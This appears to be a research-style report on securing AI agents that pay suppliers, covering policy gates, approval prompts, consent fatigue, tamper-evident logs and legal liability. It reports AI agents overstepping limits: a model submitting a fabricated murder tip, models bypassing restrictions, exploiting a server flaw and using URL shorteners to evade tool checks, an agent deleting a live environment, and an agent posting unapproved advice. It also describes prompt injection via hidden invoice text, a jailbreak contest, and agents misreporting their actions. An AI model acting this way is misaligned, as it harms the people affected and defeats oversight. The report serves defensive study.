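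The Command Gate is part of a larger design that also labels information. A component outside the model marks each document as, for example, untrusted or confidential, and the policy can use these labels. This could help when invoice 5531 contains a hidden instruction to pay invoice 5540. A rule could require Maria to confirm any payment the agent proposes after reading a document from outside the company. That would stop the payment of invoice 5540, but Maria would have to confirm almost every payment, because the agent nearly always reads an outside document first.

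The design's third part is a better solution. One component reads the invoice but cannot make payments. It passes only labelled summaries or fixed fields, such as the amount and the invoice number, to a second component that can pay. The hidden sentence never reaches the second component, although a wrong amount still could.

Bhattarai and Vu set targets for such a system, including no forbidden tool calls in injection tests, fewer than 5% of legitimate actions blocked and a typical delay below 50 milliseconds. They argue clearly for the Command Gate design but report no measurements.

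### The Open Agent Passport

Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport, published in March 2026, has working software. The passport is a signed document that lists what an agent may do and its limits, such as $5,000 per transaction. A separate policy contains the rules for each type of action. When the agent requests a tool call, the software goes through these questions in order:

- Is the passport active?
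- Does it include this type of action?
- Does a policy exist for it?
- Has someone verified the agent's owner thoroughly enough for this policy?
- Does the request break any of the policy's rules?
- Does the passport require a person's approval?

If no policy exists, the software denies the request. The rules may only compare numbers and look up items in lists, so the check always finishes and gives the same answer to the same request. The median decision took 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, excluding the time the request took to travel there. These limits make some sensible rules hard to express. Uchibeke's example is a rule that a payment requires a manager's approval, an account in the same jurisdiction and an amount below the 30-day average.

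The first version also evaluates each call separately, so several small transfers could together exceed a limit the company meant to enforce. Its specification includes "escalate", but the software doesn't implement it yet, so companies have to build the human approval step themselves. The checks also rely on the agent's own framework to call the hook every time.

#### What the contest can show

Uchibeke tested the software in a public contest with a $5,000 prize. Participants tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make transfers that it shouldn't. By March 2026 the software had made 4,437 decisions in 1,151 sessions. Uchibeke compares the easiest level with the hardest:

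| | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Any recipient, high limits | "zero capabilities, $0 limit" |
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

The two levels used the same model and software but different policies. At the easiest level, the policy allowed 581 of the 586 requests that reached it, so a participant only had to persuade the model. At the hardest level, the agent had no capabilities and a limit of $0, so it couldn't pay anyone. None of the 879 attempts at that level succeeded, but disconnecting the payment system would have produced the same result.

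In the contest, some participants at the harder levels convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, but the software check still refused it. At the easiest level, the model itself held back in only about a quarter of attempts, which also supports the case against relying on instructions.

The contest had no legitimate payments to let through, so it couldn't measure how well a usable policy separates good payments from bad ones. Uchibeke also describes the strict policy as permitting transfers to listed recipients within set limits, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of $0. Participants chose their own levels, so the two groups may also have differed.

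A fairer test would give every agent the same realistic policy and a mix of genuine and bad payments to handle. Half the agents would have the policy only in their instructions, and the other half would also face an external check. Uchibeke cites a result of this kind for PCAS, another system with fixed rules, which raised compliance with company policy from 48% to 93% across several leading models.

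Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops and operates the tested software, and discloses this in the paper. The specification is open, so other companies can build and test their own versions. Until someone does, a buyer should treat the zero result as showing that the software follows its policy, not as an estimate of how much fraud it would prevent.

### What an approver has to see

When the check escalates a request, a person has to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how little that person can learn from the usual prompt. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Later the agent asks for permission to send the auditor a file named report.csv. The tool, recipient and file name are unremarkable. But the agent built the file from the raw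 invoice rows, which the user had said not to send, and the prompt doesn't show this.

The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and collected 960 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's original instructions.

| Contents of the prompt | Forbidden requests approved | Proper requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
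| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The final version of the prompt quotes the user's restriction, lists the exact tool, file and recipient, and states what the action would do when combined with the earlier steps, with links to the evidence. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. It is uncertain whether organising those facts helped further, because after adjustment the plausible range runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer mistaken approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the forbidden requests.

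For a change of bank details, Tom would need to see the supplier's name, the old and new account numbers, who asked for the change and which document the new number came from. Surapani and colleagues would also let him edit the request or approve it once only, so that he isn't limited to broad approval or refusal.

In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), the checking software writes the approval prompt from the proposed action and current records, so an agent that has misunderstood the task can't pass its mistake on to the approver. Like a grant in EBL-Core, an approval covers one unchanged action and can be used only once. Answering an agent's question doesn't count as approval. If the agent asks Maria why she wants to cancel an order and she answers "it's a duplicate", she still has to approve the cancellation.

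Many current products fall well short of this. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production contain only a one-line raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 31 of them the prompt showed a command but not its effect. One such prompt asks for permission to run a setup script, and a user who approves it also approves whatever code the script contains.

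### Consent fatigue

Good prompts take time to read, and people read fewer of them as the number grows. In its August 2026 post, NIST warns that "overly chatty agents" teach users to click "allow" by reflex to keep their work moving, which it calls consent fatigue. This can let a bad action through, and it also undermines the accountability that approval is supposed to create. If Tom clicks without reading, the log shows that he approved a decision he never really made.

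Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved 93% of permission prompts according to the company's March 2026 figures and 97% according to its August figures. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates alone don't prove carelessness. Anthropic got stronger evidence from a controlled experiment, in which it hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

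Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company published these figures to explain why it was making the check the default, and the testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Both are reasons to expect people protecting their own systems to do somewhat better, but the gap between the testers and the check is very large.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed the code their agents wrote, 61% did this. The share was higher among developers who were aware of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents (70%) than among those who weren't (43%).

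The burden is easy to estimate. Suppose an approver gets 200 prompts a day, spends 20 seconds on each and works 20 days a month:

200 × 20 seconds = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes a day

67 minutes × 20 days ≈ 22 hours a month

The daily figure rises to about 111 minutes if each prompt takes 33.2 seconds, the time Hossain and colleagues measured for their best prompt. If one prompt a day is dangerous and the approver does as well as Anthropic's testers, she stops fewer than three of the month's 20 dangerous actions and spends about eight hours for each one she stops.

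Many people respond by letting the agent act without asking. Of the 290 incident reports, 80 involved users who had done this. In Claude Code, 62% of users had at some time turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Either choice lets some later actions run without a person approving them.

### Each step, the whole plan or only the exceptions

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of asking for permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

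| Who decides | Prompts per person | Total time | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 142 s | 59.6% |
| A model, which refers some actions to the person | 10.0 | 120 s | 53.9% |
| Standing rules that the person sets first | 10.9 | 129 s | 39.6% |

Requiring approval for every action gave the best protection, but 18 prompts in one short session are too few to show whether people would lose patience. The standing rules did worst because people avoided deciding in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two thirds of the time. A company's payment rules should do better if they settle most cases without asking a person.

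Approving a whole plan can replace forty decisions with one. People also seem to read plans more critically, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see and only 3% of single prompts, though some of those rejections probably concern clumsy plans rather than dangerous ones. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce fatigue. But a plan may leave out the detail that matters, so EBL-Core requires a complete action before any decision. If the plan lists the supplier, amount and account for all forty invoices, and an external check refuses anything that isn't on the list, Maria's one approval is a much stronger safeguard.

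The third option is to require approval only for exceptions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents may read and edit files in the user's own project without asking. Changes elsewhere need confirmation, and so does every job submitted to the computing system, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. Letting an agent read freely is reasonable in a project folder, but the premature reads in DeputyBench suggest that confidential bank files need a separate check.

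*Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites an 84% reduction in Claude Code's prompts when the agent can act freely inside a sandbox. That reduction would cut the approver's 200 prompts to 32, which would take about 11 minutes a day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a wider move away from routine prompts, with operators combining plan reviews and warnings about irreversible actions, depending on the task's length and stakes.

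In Maria's department, the rules could let a payment run if the account is unchanged, the goods have arrived and the sum is within her limit. Tom might then see ten exceptions a day, which would take him less than six minutes at 33 seconds each. If one dangerous request arrives each day and is always among the exceptions, and Tom does as well as the volunteers with the best prompt, he would stop about 15 of the month's 20 dangerous requests. This estimate is probably optimistic, because half the requests in that study were forbidden, which would make it easier to stay alert.

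The estimate also assumes that the rules pick out the right ten. A dangerous payment that looks routine would run without anyone seeing it, so somebody should still examine a random sample of the payments the rules allowed. A model can help find exceptions the rules miss, but it misses some too. In Anthropic's March tests, its automated check let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, while blocking only 0.4% of ordinary actions. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Tom should likewise keep the decision on a new bank account for a supplier.

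## Records, responsibility and law

When a payment goes wrong, people ask who is accountable, and they may mean any of four things. The investigator wants to trace the payment to its cause. The company's lawyer wants proof nobody involved can plausibly deny. The finance director wants to know whose job it was to prevent the mistake, and the supplier wants to be paid.

| Meaning | Question | What would answer it for Maria's $8,400 |
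|---|---|---|
| Traceability | What caused the action? | A log that links the payment to Maria's request, the agent and the rules in force |
| Non-repudiation | Can anyone involved deny it? | A signature on the exact payment that only one person or agent could have made |
| Answerability | Who must explain it and put it right? | A named person with the power to change or stop the agent |
| Liability | Who must pay, or face a penalty? | Contracts, statutes and courts |

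### Traceable, but nobody's job

Suppose Maria's $8,400 went to a thief on Tuesday because an engineer had deleted the agent's instruction about changed bank details. With a good log, the investigator establishes this within an hour, then tries to find out who is accountable for it. Maria asked the agent to pay a genuine invoice. The engineer was tidying up, and nobody had told him that a payment control depended on that line. The agent's sponsor left in June, and her manager inherited the role without being told. None of them had the job of making sure that the agent paid the right people.

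Conversely, the head of accounts payable may accept responsibility for everything the agent does, while the log contains only the name of a shared service account. She then has to answer for a payment she can't explain and has little chance of preventing the next one.

A company can close the first gap before the agent starts work by naming one person who is responsible for the agent's instructions and another who is responsible for the payment policy. Both need the power to stop the agent and enough time to supervise it, because otherwise they could be blamed for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

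### Proof that nobody can deny

Maria might deny requesting the payment. A log entry naming her is weak evidence against her if an administrator could have written it. A digital signature is stronger evidence, but *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a key proves only possession. A valid signature shows that something used Maria's key, but not that she was at the keyboard or that the agent was running the program the company approved.

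The proposed system tries to prove both who is operating an agent and which program the agent is running. The agent first compares its operator with a stored biometric template, such as a record of the person's face. The agent's public identifier is a hash, a short code computed from its program, which the owner registers on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. The agent then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an outsider verify that the right person was running the registered program without seeing the biometric data or the program itself. In the prototype, verification takes milliseconds.

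This would make it hard for Maria to deny that she had started the agent. It wouldn't prove that she wanted the money to go to that account, because an approved program run by an authorized person can still follow instructions hidden in an invoice. If a dispute is likely, her signature on the complete payment, including the supplier, amount and account number, is better evidence of what she intended. But if she approves many payments a day, she may sign one without reading it.

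### What the record has to contain

In most disputes, the question of signatures doesn't come up because the log lacks more basic information. The table lists what an investigator needs, using the Tuesday payment as an example.

| Entry | Example | What she couldn't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Maria, logged in at 8:52 | Who asked |
| Agent and version | ap-agent, with a fingerprint of its model, instructions and tools | Whether someone had changed the agent |
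| Delegation | One payment for invoice 5531, valid until 9:20 | Whether the agent went beyond the request |
| Policy version | Supplier payments, version 12 | Which rules applied that morning |
| Evidence consulted | Supplier record, revision 7, read at 9:13 | What the company's records contained at the time |
| Exact action | $8,400 to the account ending 4471 | Whether the payment that ran was the one the company checked |
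| Approver | None required, under version 12 | Whether a person reviewed the payment |
| Outcome | Accepted by the bank at 9:14, with its reference number | Whether the money left |

The evidence is the easiest entry to get wrong. If the log records only that the agent read the supplier's record, an investigator who opens that record a month later will find Tom's approval in it, even though he gave it on Wednesday, the day after the payment. So the log has to identify the revision the agent read, and the company has to keep old revisions. If a person approved the action, the log should also include the prompt they saw, because approving "run setup script" means much less than approving a named account.

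The logging program should write one entry just before it sends a payment and another, recording the outcome, when the bank replies. If it writes only after the reply, a crash while it waits leaves no record of the payment. With two entries, someone can see that an outcome is missing and call the bank before the agent tries again. The log should also include refusals and reads, since the company would otherwise have no trace of an agent that opened a confidential bank file and then correctly declined to pay.

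It is uncertain how many companies could produce such a record. In the Gravitee survey, nearly half of the organisations used shared API keys, which an investigator can trace at best to a group. Gravitee sells software for managing APIs and agents, so it benefits if companies believe they have this problem. The figure is also only indirect evidence of whether a company can trace an action to a person, because it describes credentials.

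### Detecting changes to the log

Anyone who can edit the log can change what the investigator concludes. A hash chain doesn't prevent such edits, but it makes them detectable. The logging program computes a short code from each entry together with the code before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs for which the function H gives the same code. If someone alters the account number in entry 40, h₄₀ no longer matches, and neither does any later code.

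A person who controls the whole log could recompute every code from entry 40 onwards. The company therefore has to send the latest code regularly to someone that person can't control, such as an outside auditor. If the auditor receives it every hour, an intruder who breaks in at 10:20 can rewrite the entries made since 10:00 without detection. Changes to earlier entries would be detectable because the recomputed codes wouldn't match the auditor's copy.

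The chain cannot reveal an entry that was false from the start, or a payment the agent made by a route that produced no entry. Regularly comparing the log with the bank statement will find the missing payments. To reduce false entries, the external check should write the log, and the agent should have no permission to write to it.

### The agent's own explanation

If Maria asks the agent why it used the new account number, its answer will probably be clear and reasonable, but it is weak evidence of the actual reason. The model generates the answer from the text in its context, much as it would explain somebody else's decision, and doesn't look up a record of what caused its earlier output. Liu and colleagues found runs in which an agent's report was wrong even about what it had done, which is simpler to report than why it did it.

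A better way to test an explanation of a model's actions is to change one fact and run the task again. Anthropic did this in September 2026, when it reassessed incidents in which its models had taken offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. The models may have acted that way because they believed their targets were part of a simulation, so Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that they were not. Claude Mythos 5 then acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. A mistaken belief about the setting therefore can't have been the whole explanation.

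An investigator could test Maria's agent in the same way, by running Tuesday's task twenty times with the original invoice and twenty times with the hidden text removed. If the agent pays the thief in eighteen of the first twenty runs and none of the second, the hidden text was very probably the cause. The test needs many runs because a model can respond differently to the same input. It is possible only if the company has kept the exact version of the agent and everything it read.

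### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. In an automated test, the model was making up tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was about the murder and had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the website contained no description.

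The scope of the task was the first boundary to fail. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in anywhere, open accounts, buy things, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but it had not forbidden submitting forms. With a list of prohibitions, whatever the author forgets is allowed. If Anthropic had instead listed the permitted actions, such as reading pages and drafting entries, forgetting one would only have left the test incomplete.

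Better instructions might not have been enough, however. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes another case, in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submission. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", where Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This explanation fits the government forms better than the murder tip, which no instruction prohibited. After the tip came to light, Anthropic added a validation step for future tests, which suggests that nothing outside the model had been checking what it sent.

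Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and others that reached data behind a fee or an access token. Some used URL shortening services to get around the limits of their web-fetching tool. This last case is an example of an unchecked second route, because a check on the address an agent submits can miss the address a short link leads to.

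Detection was slower still. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, according to the dates in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police, who had not known about the tip until then, called the delay "unacceptable". They found the message in the website's records once they knew to look. Anthropic and the police therefore both had records that could have revealed the problem in July, but neither had a reason to read them.

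The consequences were small because the tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic described the real-world impact of all the cases it had found as minimal. The police credited their own safeguards for that but said the incident was still serious. Anthropic switched off internet access in its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A company whose agent pays suppliers needs to discover mistakes sooner, because a bank may be able to recall a payment after a day but probably not after ten weeks.

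### Amazon's broad role

The Philadelphia test had no employee at the keyboard. At Amazon, an engineer was using an AI tool with their own permissions. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about what went wrong.

Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* retells a newspaper report based on anonymous employees' accounts. According to those employees, Amazon's coding assistant Kiro was working autonomously in December 2025 when it ran into a problem. It chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour outage followed.

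Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. The outage affected one service, which customers use to analyse their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts, but that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected".

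Both accounts can be true, because the employees describe what chose the deletion and Amazon describes the permissions that allowed it. Amazon has a commercial interest in clearing Kiro, which it sells, but its explanation of how the permissions failed is convincing. The agent inherited an engineer's role, which allowed more than the task needed. A separate limit on what the agent could do to live systems would have stopped the deletion even with the engineer's role misconfigured.

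Amazon also argues, less convincingly, that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. A person with the same role would have had permission to delete the environment, but would have had to decide to do it, and many engineers would have hesitated. A role that is too broad may do no harm for years and then cause an outage soon after an agent starts to use it.

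The term "user error" also doesn't identify who is accountable. The user might be the engineer who ran Kiro, or whoever gave the role its permissions. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, but The Stack observes that it didn't specify who counts as a peer. If the peer can be another agent, it may repeat the first agent's mistake.

After later outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that only one had involved AI tools and that its cause was again unrelated to AI. This time Amazon also blamed its own systems for letting a team's mistake spread further than it should have. That finding is more useful because the company can redesign the systems that let mistakes spread, even though it can't stop engineers from making them.

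### Meta's bad advice

In Meta's case, a person carried out the harmful step. The Information reported in 2026 that a Meta engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent then posted an answer there without approval. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee acted on the advice, and for over two hours engineers could see large amounts of data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. It confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled".

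The engineer had asked for an analysis, so the agent exceeded its delegation when it published one. A rule allowing it to draft posts but not send them would have prevented this. The rule would not have protected the data if the engineer had read the draft, found it plausible and posted it himself. The employee who followed the advice apparently had enough authority to expose the data, and no second check caught the mistake. A company needs a second check on any change that opens sensitive data to new readers, whether a person or an agent suggested it.

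An access log would probably identify only the employee. An investigator would also need the forum post, which carries the agent's name, to learn that the idea came from an agent. Meta's reply addresses what people did with the data, but Meta doesn't dispute that they could see it, which is a failure of access control even if nobody looked.

### Who answers in law

None of these companies argued that the agent itself should be held responsible. Lin and colleagues describe two models of responsibility. In one, the agent would be a legal person and bear liability itself. In the other, it is a tool bound to a person or organisation that is responsible for it. They consider only the second workable at present, because the law doesn't recognise AI as a person.

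Air Canada tried something close to the first model in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website ruled out such claims after travel, so Air Canada refused him the money. The airline suggested to the tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

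The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But the reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to an agent that a company has deliberately connected to its bank account.

Maria's supplier wouldn't need to rely on it. The company owes $8,400 for the chairs, and paying a thief doesn't ordinarily cancel a debt. The supplier can demand its money without knowing whether a clerk, an agent or an engineer made the mistake, so the company can be liable even if it can't trace the payment. The log becomes important when the company tries to recover the loss from the firm that sold it the agent. The contract with that firm may matter even more, since software vendors commonly limit their liability.

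Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant in a civil lawsuit who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or point to another party's share of the fault. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case, and the statute doesn't divide the cost between the company that built an agent and the company that used it. Amazon's reply about Kiro made nearly the opposite argument, that a person was to blame rather than the AI.

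The EU's AI Act imposes duties before any harm occurs, but its duties on logs and oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit would usually be in this class, while one that pays suppliers ordinarily would not. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

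That last duty comes close to answerability because it requires people with real power over the system. The logging duty is looser. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a result. For other systems, a company could apparently comply with logs that don't identify the user. Logs kept for only six months may also be deleted before an auditor needs them.

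When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, so a deployer should confirm which date applies to its system.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, use technical controls and inform the people who work with the agent. It also asks them to make humans "meaningfully accountable" by allocating responsibilities inside the organisation and among its suppliers, and by choosing the points at which a person must approve an action. A company that followed this advice would probably have discovered that nobody was accountable for Maria's agent as a whole. Because the framework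 carries no penalties, it helps someone outside the company mainly where a contract refers to it.

### Traceability and privacy

The supplier knows which company owes it money, but the Philadelphia police had only a message that didn't show which company's software had written it. One solution is to make every agent disclose who is behind it, and several vendors of identity software already treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement. But every website operator and business an agent deals with would then learn who its owner is and could build a profile of that person.

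*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system designed to avoid this. The system ties an agent to a verified person or organisation but hides the name from everyone the agent deals with. Three of the paper's four authors work for public bodies that take part in the system. The paper predates the planned launch in the third quarter of 2026 and reports no measurements from the system's use.

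They argue that a legal remedy requires attribution, meaning a reliable path from a harmful action to a definite person or organisation. Monitoring, public reputations and preventive checks are all useful, but someone who watches an anonymous agent in perfect detail will "still have no defendant". The path has two links, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to its owner. The system creates them as follows:

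1. The owner proves her identity, including a check of her face, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security.
2. The ministry's service sends a reference number, without her name, to the State Information Center, a separate government body.
3. The agent creates a pair of keys. The center registers the public key and issues a credential which states that the agent belongs to a verified owner.
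4. When a website or business requires it, the agent presents proof of this credential with each call, and the recipient keeps the proof.
5. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority first compels the center to hand over the reference number and then compels the ministry to match it to a name.

He and colleagues call this split-knowledge binding, because neither body can identify an agent's owner alone:

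| Party | What it knows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Which person has the reference number | Which agents are hers |
| State Information Center | Which agents belong to that number | Her name |
| Website or business | That the agent has a verified owner | Her name and the reference number |
| Legal authority, after compelling both | The agent and its owner | |

The protection from businesses is strong, since they never receive the name. The protection from the state is much weaker, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Both bodies belong to the same state, and no technical barrier prevents an improper search once an authority has compelled them both. He and colleagues answer that such a search at least leaves a record in two places. The record restrains an authority only if an independent court or the public can inspect it, which depends on the country, not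 the design.

Cryptography could provide a firmer barrier. In a threshold system, several parties each hold part of a key, and enough of them must cooperate to identify an owner. This resists abuse better, as He and colleagues concede, but they object that it is hard to manage for a whole country and that the state would probably appoint the key holders anyway. The EU's digital identity wallet instead lets users decide what to disclose. That protects them from the state as well, but a user who has caused harm can choose to disclose nothing.

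They propose choosing between these designs by asking whether businesses or the state pose the greater threat to the people concerned. If courts can't restrain the authority that does the tracing, they advise against deploying a system like theirs. They apply the test to China but leave open the result, which matters most to an outsider, because they consider it a legal question outside the paper's scope.

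The system also has gaps in attribution. An agent that starts helper agents may share its key with them, in which case a trace identifies the group but not the agent that acted. The named owner may have registered the agent as a front for somebody else. Registration is voluntary, and an unregistered agent can still use any website that doesn't ask for proof. All of a person's agents share one reference number, so the State Information Center can link their activities even without the person's name.

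Such a system might have helped the Philadelphia police if their form had required a credential. They would have known at once from the proof that an agent had sent the tip, and they could have used a court order to find its owner. It would probably not have shortened the 72 days, because the police would not have sought a trace while the tip was in their spam folder.

The choice is easier for a company because its identity is usually already public. The system by He and colleagues verifies organisations against a business register, so a trace from outside would end at Maria's employer. Only the employer's log identifies Maria, and it also records her working day minute by minute. A manager could use it to count her requests or compare her errors with Priya's, and staff who expect this may avoid the agent or share a login.

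The company can split its own knowledge in a similar way. The payment log would contain a random number in place of Maria's name, and the internal audit team would hold the list that matches numbers to people and record a reason each time it looked one up. Deleting a name from the hash chain would break every later code, but if the names are only in the separate list, the company can delete them when the law or its own policy requires and leave the chain intact. The arrangement works well for a staff of four hundred, but in a department of three, the spending limits and working hours in the log would soon reveal which number is Maria's.
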